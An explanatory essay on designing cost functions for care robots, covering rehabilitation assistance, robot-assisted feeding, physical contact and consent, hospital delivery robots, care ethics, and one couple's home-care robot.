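For most household jobs, an engineer can start with time, effort and distance and then add what those terms leave out. In care, those terms may be wrong. A therapist wants a patient to work hard at relearning to walk, someone eating lunch may not want to finish sooner, and a robot can't help a person into a jacket from a metre away. An engineer who copies a delivery robot's cost function into a care robot may therefore penalise the effort, time or closeness that care requires.

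### Effort in rehabilitation

After a stroke or a spinal injury, people practise movements with a therapist who gives as little help as possible, a principle called assisting as needed. A robot designed to minimise the patient's effort would move the leg for them at every step. HATP's effort balancing would make a similar mistake by treating the patient's effort as a burden to share. *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* describes "slacking", in which patients also learn to limit their own effort, supplying only the force a task strictly needs and leaving the rest to the machine.

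Emken, Bobrow and Reinkensmeyer (2005), in *Robotic movement training as an optimization problem*, turned this principle into a cost function. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, then set out the derivation in full and tested it on people walking on a treadmill. For each step, the robot minimises

J = ½ × e² + ½ × λ × R²

Here e is the error in the height of the coming step, R is the force the robot applies, and λ sets how heavily that force is penalized. The second term penalizes the robot's help so that the patient has something left to do, whereas the similar term in an ordinary planner is meant to save energy.

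If the leg behaves like a spring of stiffness K, a force R moves the step by R/K. The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to R is zero:

e/K + λ × R = 0, so R = −e / (λK)

The robot pushes against the error, and pushes less when λ is larger. But e belongs to a step the person hasn't taken yet, so the robot has to predict it. Emken and colleagues use a model in which the person's own muscle force u changes from step to step:

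next u = f_H × u − g_H × e

The person corrects part of the last error and otherwise keeps only a fraction f_H of the previous force. This forgetting factor is below 1 because people relax when nothing goes wrong. Putting the model into the robot's rule gives

next R = f_R × R − g_R × K × e

f_R = f_H / (λK² + 1)

g_R = (f_H − g_H/K) / (λK² + 1)

plus a term for the impairment, which is small if the impairment is constant and f_H is close to 1. The robot's rule has the same form as the person's. Because λ is positive, f_R is always smaller than f_H, so the robot forgets faster than the person does.

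In earlier measurements on ten people, K averaged 3.0 newtons per centimetre and f_H averaged 0.76. With λ at 0.1, f_R is 0.76/1.9, or 0.40. After three steps without errors, a robot force of 10 newtons drops to 0.6, while a muscle force of 10 newtons drops only to 4.4. Small errors then return, and the person has to correct most of them. If the robot forgot more slowly than the person, the person would relax first and the robot would take over the work.

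The experiment used ten healthy people with a simulated impairment. A robot pushed one leg upwards with a force of about 6% of body weight as it swung forward, so people stepped too high until they learned to counteract it. The same robot supplied the assistance, and the first errors were significantly smaller with it. To find out whether people had learned, the researchers switched the forces off without warning. Someone who has learned to press the leg down keeps pressing for a few steps, and the size of this after-effect shows how much they learned.

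Four of the ten also walked with f_R set to 0.90, so that the robot forgot more slowly than the average person. It eventually cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and the after-effects were significantly smaller. In the formula, an f_R of 0.90 corresponds to a λ of about −0.02, so even a very small reward for helping leads the robot to do the patient's work for them.

Even with λ at 0.1, the assistance didn't fade completely, because a little help always lowers the sum of the two squared terms. With a steady push of 10 newtons and average values for the parameters, including a g_H of 0.8, the equations settle with the person and the robot each cancelling about 3.4 newtons and the step 1 cm too high. Emken and colleagues solved this by having the robot ignore errors within the person's normal variation, which was about 4 cm either way on average. The assistance then faded to zero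 for all ten people, and the after-effects did not differ significantly from those of learning without help. Before the change, the after-effects had tended to be smaller than those of learning without help, but that difference wasn't significant either.

The researchers set the priorities by choosing the cost function and λ, and they call both choices heuristic. In simulation, smaller values of λ produced a robot that never reduced its assistance, and larger values allowed big errors. They also warn that assistance can slow learning. Where mistakes are safe, people may learn faster from a robot that amplifies their errors, so the sign of the error term can change too. In a clinic, a therapist and a patient would have to decide how many bad steps to accept for a faster recovery.

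The subjects were healthy and adapted within tens of steps, whereas rehabilitation takes months. *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues, 2008) describes a controller for post-stroke training that learns what the patient can do and has an added term to reduce its own force.

### Time in robot-assisted feeding

For people who can't lift a fork, a robot arm can pick up food and bring it to the mouth. Seconds per bite would be an obvious cost, but Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, found that time and path length revealed little about comfort. They use two other costs. By efficiency they mean the share of the food that ends up in the mouth, not speed:

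efficiency cost = (volume left outside the mouth / original volume)^(1/3)

The comfort cost favours a cone that widens outwards from the mouth. For one point on the arm, fork or food, it is roughly

comfort cost = 1 − exp(−α × offset² / distance²)

where distance is how far the point is in front of the mouth, offset is how far it is from the line straight out of the mouth, and α sets how quickly the cost rises. A point 5 cm off the line at half a metre costs the same as a point 1 cm off the line at 10 cm. The cost rises faster above the mouth than below it, which keeps the arm out of the person's view. The planner adds the comfort cost along the path, and both costs at the final position, to the distance the food travels.

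The cube root in the efficiency cost encodes a judgement about how much food a mouthful should contain. Getting half a carrot into the mouth lowers the cost from 1 to 0.79, and getting seven eighths in lowers it to 0.5. The last eighth therefore lowers the cost as much as the first seven together. Belkhale and colleagues chose the root to steer the search towards efficient positions, which is reasonable for somebody who chews and swallows easily. For somebody at risk of choking, a smaller bite is better, so the term has the wrong sign.

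Six people tested the method by eating carrots held on the fork at four different angles. They rated the combined cost significantly better than a fixed final position for comfort, ease of biting and overall rank, and also ranked it above either cost alone. They tended to lean in when the fork came from below and move back when it came from above. None of the six had a disability, because the study took place under Covid restrictions, so the results are weak evidence about people who can't lean in or back.

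For *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) recruited people with mobility impairments. Ten of them ate fruit from a robot at two speeds, alone and in company. Their ratings of the two speeds didn't differ significantly, but they tended to prefer the faster robot when alone and to feel safer with the slower one in company, perhaps because they weren't watching it. In another test, the robot waited an extra five seconds after the person opened their mouth, and no one noticed. A cost function that penalizes every second would make the planner sacrifice some comfort to avoid a delay that participants didn't notice.

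The moment at which the robot offers a bite may matter more than its speed. In *WAFFLE (2025)*, 15 people judged whether the timing was appropriate:

| What triggers the next bite | Appropriate when eating alone | Appropriate in company |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed interval | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| An open mouth | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Wearable sensors that detect chewing | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

When eating alone, nearly half the participants found the fixed interval inappropriate. When they ate with others, it did as well as the sensors, and waiting for an open mouth did slightly worse, possibly because people also open their mouths to talk. Differences of two people in 15 could easily be chance. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service (2026)* likewise argues that a robot at a shared table has to follow the conversation and the group's behaviour as well as the eating.

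Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked how much the robot should decide. In the version with the least autonomy, the person chose how the robot picked up the food, how it brought the food to the mouth and when. Three other versions each automated one of those choices. Eight more people with impairments judged the versions from videos. Neither group showed a statistically significant preference among the versions. People found the least autonomous version more work than the fully autonomous one, but automating a single choice didn't make it less work. They said they would accept a more autonomous robot even if it failed to pick up food about 30% of the time, or to deliver it about 25% of the time.

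Pressing a button takes effort but also gives control, so an engineer can't assume that fewer button presses are better. One participant wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything else, and then added, "but what I do want to control is the speed".

For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. The interviews produced 46 types of request, some of which contradicted each other. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it came near the head. Another, with a breathing tube in the neck, had to eat slowly, so an average speed would be wrong for both.

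FEAST lets people change settings instead of estimating one weight for everybody. For picking up a bite, the settings include the robot's speed (low, medium or high), how long it waits before continuing on its own (5 to 100 seconds), and whether it asks for confirmation. The person types or says what they want, a language model turns the request into changes to the settings, and the software checks that each value is within its permitted range. FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier systems.

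Two people with disabilities, who had helped design FEAST and co-authored the paper, each ate three meals with it at home. The robot picked up food successfully about 89% of the time and delivered it about 93% of the time. Researchers had to step in 18 times over the six meals, mostly for hardware and network faults. An occupational therapist who hadn't worked on the system then tried ten scenarios and preferred the personalised version in all of them.

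When eating dinner alone, one of the two users asked, "Feed me as fast as you can". At a dinner with company, the same person set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing, found that too short, and kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. They said they would set it much longer next time, which would not have been possible if the range of 5 to 100 seconds also applied to that timer. The user set the priorities at these meals, but only within limits engineers had chosen.

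### Distance when the task needs contact

Lowering the weight on clearance doesn't make a feeding robot work. Suppose a planner minimises

centimetres left to the mouth + w / (centimetres of clearance from the face)

If both distances are about the same, the cost is lowest when the fork is √w centimetres from the mouth. The fork stops 10 cm away when w is 100 and 1 cm away when w is 1, and no positive w brings it into the mouth. If the engineer sets w to zero, the fork reaches the mouth, but nothing in the cost keeps it away from the person's eyes.

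Some people can't do without the contact. Two of the ten participants in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues could hardly move their necks, so the robot had to place the food inside their mouths. FEAST stops in front of the mouth by default and goes inside only at the user's request. The clearance rule has to change during the movement, for example like this:

| Stage of a bite | What the cost can count | What every plan must meet |
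|---|---|---|
| Approach | Path length, closeness to the face, blocking the view | No contact, and a stop at the first touch |
| Waiting in front of the mouth | Nothing for time | No movement towards the person until they signal |
| Inside the mouth | Smoothness and the angle of the fork | Limits on force and speed |
| Withdrawal | Smoothness, then path length | The same limits, and an immediate start when the person signals |

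**Force** depends on how stiffly the arm holds its position. Suppose somebody coughs and their head moves 2 cm towards the fork. An arm with a stiffness of 50 newtons per centimetre pushes back with 100 newtons, while one with a stiffness of 2 newtons per centimetre pushes back with 4 newtons. Before the fork enters the mouth, FEAST switches to a compliant controller, which lets the arm give way. Its fork holder also has a weak point that breaks under excessive force.

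The speed limit needs to be lower near the face. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a fast setting that was four times as fast as the slow one for most movements but only twice as fast for the approach to the face. Leaving the mouth may need different handling from entering it. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing (2022)* uses a separate controller for each and notes that earlier work considered comfort on the way to the mouth but not inside it.

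Consent should be a constraint, because saving time never justifies bypassing it. FEAST asks the person to confirm that they are ready, then waits for them to open their mouth. If the cost function penalized that wait, the planner would treat the person's hesitation as a delay to shorten. People can also withdraw consent without speaking. One person Jenamani and colleagues interviewed said that if they turned their head to look at something, the robot shouldn't try to feed them there.

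The robot can misread these signals. One FEAST user created a new gesture, holding the mouth open for longer, because ordinary talking would have triggered the usual detector. When the other user leaned forward to drink, the software mistook the movement for the nod that meant "finished" and moved the cup away too soon. That user asked for a button to end each sip, but the language model also applied it to bites and face wipes. The user discovered this mistake by asking the system how it decided that a transfer was over. A wrong setting here is more serious than one that makes a household robot drive an extra metre, because it can affect when a tool leaves somebody's mouth.

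In dressing and lifting, contact lasts for most of the job. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance? (2021)* covered feeding, fitting shoes and putting on a jacket, and let preferences set the robot's speed, how much it talked and which actions it chose. Its participants were able-bodied, so their answers are weak evidence about somebody with a stiff shoulder. If a person has agreed to have a sleeve pulled over their hand, the robot should still ask again before raising their arm. When told to stop, a feeding arm can back away, but a robot holding a person above a bed has to lower them to the nearest support, slowly and within its force limits.

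### Right of way in a hospital

A delivery robot that takes the shortest route and relies on people to step aside finishes sooner by delaying them. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) observed staff at one hospital working with such a robot and found that its reception varied widely between units. Boinot summarises the reasons in *A robot as a co-worker?*, where the post-natal unit came to see the robot as a useful and necessary colleague. Unlike busier units, it had few critical situations, staff with fewer tasks to juggle, and a maintenance worker who was always there to load the linen and didn't also have to move patients.

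The robot's routes saved time for whoever would otherwise have carried the load. They took time from the people who loaded it, unloaded it or made way for it, who weren't always the people whose time it saved. Suppose a trip saves a porter 10 minutes, takes 2 minutes of a nurse's time for unloading, and holds up four people in the corridor for 30 seconds each. The hospital gains 6 minutes overall. But if staff on a busy ward are so stretched that each of their minutes is worth three of the porter's, the 4 minutes lost count as 12, which is more than the 10 saved. In the post-natal unit, where somebody was free to deal with the robot, the same trip would still have been worthwhile.

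A cost function that counts only the robot's route doesn't capture the differences between these wards. The hospital that buys the robot sees the overall saving, while a nurse on the busy ward sees only the interruptions. Boinot concludes that designers should fit a robot to the working culture of each unit rather than to the organisation as a whole. An engineer could do some of this with settings for each unit, such as a penalty for every minute of staff time used, deliveries outside the busiest hours, and a constraint that the robot always gives way to a bed. That constraint needs a fallback, such as a place to wait, or the robot will block the corridor.

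Adjusting the cost function's weights won't provide a person to unload the linen, though. One hospital's experience can't separate the effects of the robot's driving from those of staffing, but a trial could. The hospital could keep the robot's routes the same on a busy ward and assign somebody to meet it for a month. If the complaints stopped, changing the cost function would have been the wrong fix.

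### Whether care is an outcome

So far, the remedy has been to find better terms and constraints. The ethicist van Wynsberghe's approach, care-centred value-sensitive design, starts earlier. Value-sensitive design is a method for building values into a technology during its design. The care-centred version also requires assessing whether the practice the robot will enter, such as feeding residents in a nursing home, meets the conditions of a care practice.

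As Coghlan, Lederman and Waycott explain, van Wynsberghe builds on the work of the care ethicist Joan Tronto. Tronto describes good care in terms of attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and responsiveness to how the other person receives the care. An engineer using van Wynsberghe's approach would describe who does what in the care practice now, then ask how each of these four elements would change once the robot took over part of the work.

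Suppose a nurse brings lunch ten minutes late, sees that breakfast is still on the tray, asks why, and learns about a sore tooth. A robot that brought the lunch on time and warmer would score higher on punctuality and temperature, but nobody would have noticed the tooth. On van Wynsberghe's view, care is a relationship between people, so noticing a need and responding to it are part of the care itself, and a score for delivered lunches measures only one piece of it.

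An engineer can reply that the robot at the bedroom door must still go in, wait or fetch the nurse, and that choosing one ranks it above the others. If nobody writes this ranking down, the software's defaults will determine it. Care-centred design also gives the engineer little help in writing the ranking. Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis on making the method usable in robotics, agrees that technical efficiency and the relational side of care have become separated, but describes the method as a theoretical model without practical tools.

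The engineer could try to include the relationship between nurse and patient in the cost function. For example, if each robot delivery saves a nurse 8 minutes, the planner could add a 15-minute penalty whenever a delivery would replace a patient's only visit of the morning. The nurse would then take lunch to the patients nobody else has visited, and the robot would take it to the rest. This is probably better than the original plan, but the cost function still treats a nurse who puts down the tray and hurries away the same as one who sits and asks about breakfast.

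The engineer is right that the robot needs a ranking, but Van Wynsberghe's argument applies mainly to which jobs the robot gets and what happens to the time it saves, which are decided outside the ranking. The robot may improve the relationship between staff and patients if the institution uses the 8 minutes for conversation. Changing the planner's weights can't restore the visits lost if the institution cuts a shift instead. An institution could check the effect by recording what staff do with the saved time and by asking patients, before and after the change, whether somebody notices when something is wrong.

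### A robot in one couple's home

*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a home where the saved time clearly goes to the carer. Brian Marquis has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. His wife, Brenda, looks after him from a motorised wheelchair, and the couple had trouble finding enough human help. They live with a wheeled robot they call Robbie, a Hello Robot Stretch 4, which sells for nearly $30,000. A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire runs the robot with funding from the National Institute on Aging.

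Robbie spends much of the day at its charging station. It comes out to remind Brian to eat, drink and take medicine, and it asks whether he wants to exercise before showing him a workout video. It starts prompting him to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. A reminder to wash is little help to someone on the sofa, so this timing makes the prompt useful in a way that saving travel time could not.

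The report describes benefits for both of them. Brian said he can't remember to wash his face and that the robot "just really kind of set me free almost". Brenda said it frees her from hours of daily work, and that she can now leave him with Robbie while she buys groceries or plays mahjong. However, the report covers only one couple, whose robot was backed by a university laboratory, and gives no figures for missed prompts or failures.

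All three parties had some say in the priorities. Brenda went looking for a robot. Momotaz Begum, who leads the university's work, wants to reduce the burden on caregivers, and her laboratory had also asked older adults in memory care units what kind of robot they would like. Many preferred a pet-like design and thought Stretch looked like a coat hanger, though Begum says the team learned over time that the look doesn't matter. Brian can answer yes or no when the robot asks about exercise. The robot's care protocol hangs on the couple's wall, so a visitor can read what it will do, whereas most people couldn't learn that from a costmap.

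A list of reminders doesn't specify what the robot should do when Brian refuses one. If it minimised missed workouts, it would keep asking and largely disregard his refusal. If it called Brenda after every refusal, and Brian refused one prompt in five, she would get an average of one call in an afternoon with five prompts, perhaps during a game. The couple could settle this in advance by adding a line to the protocol for each reminder. They might decide that the robot should drop a refused workout, offer a refused drink again after half an hour, and call Brenda about a refused medicine.
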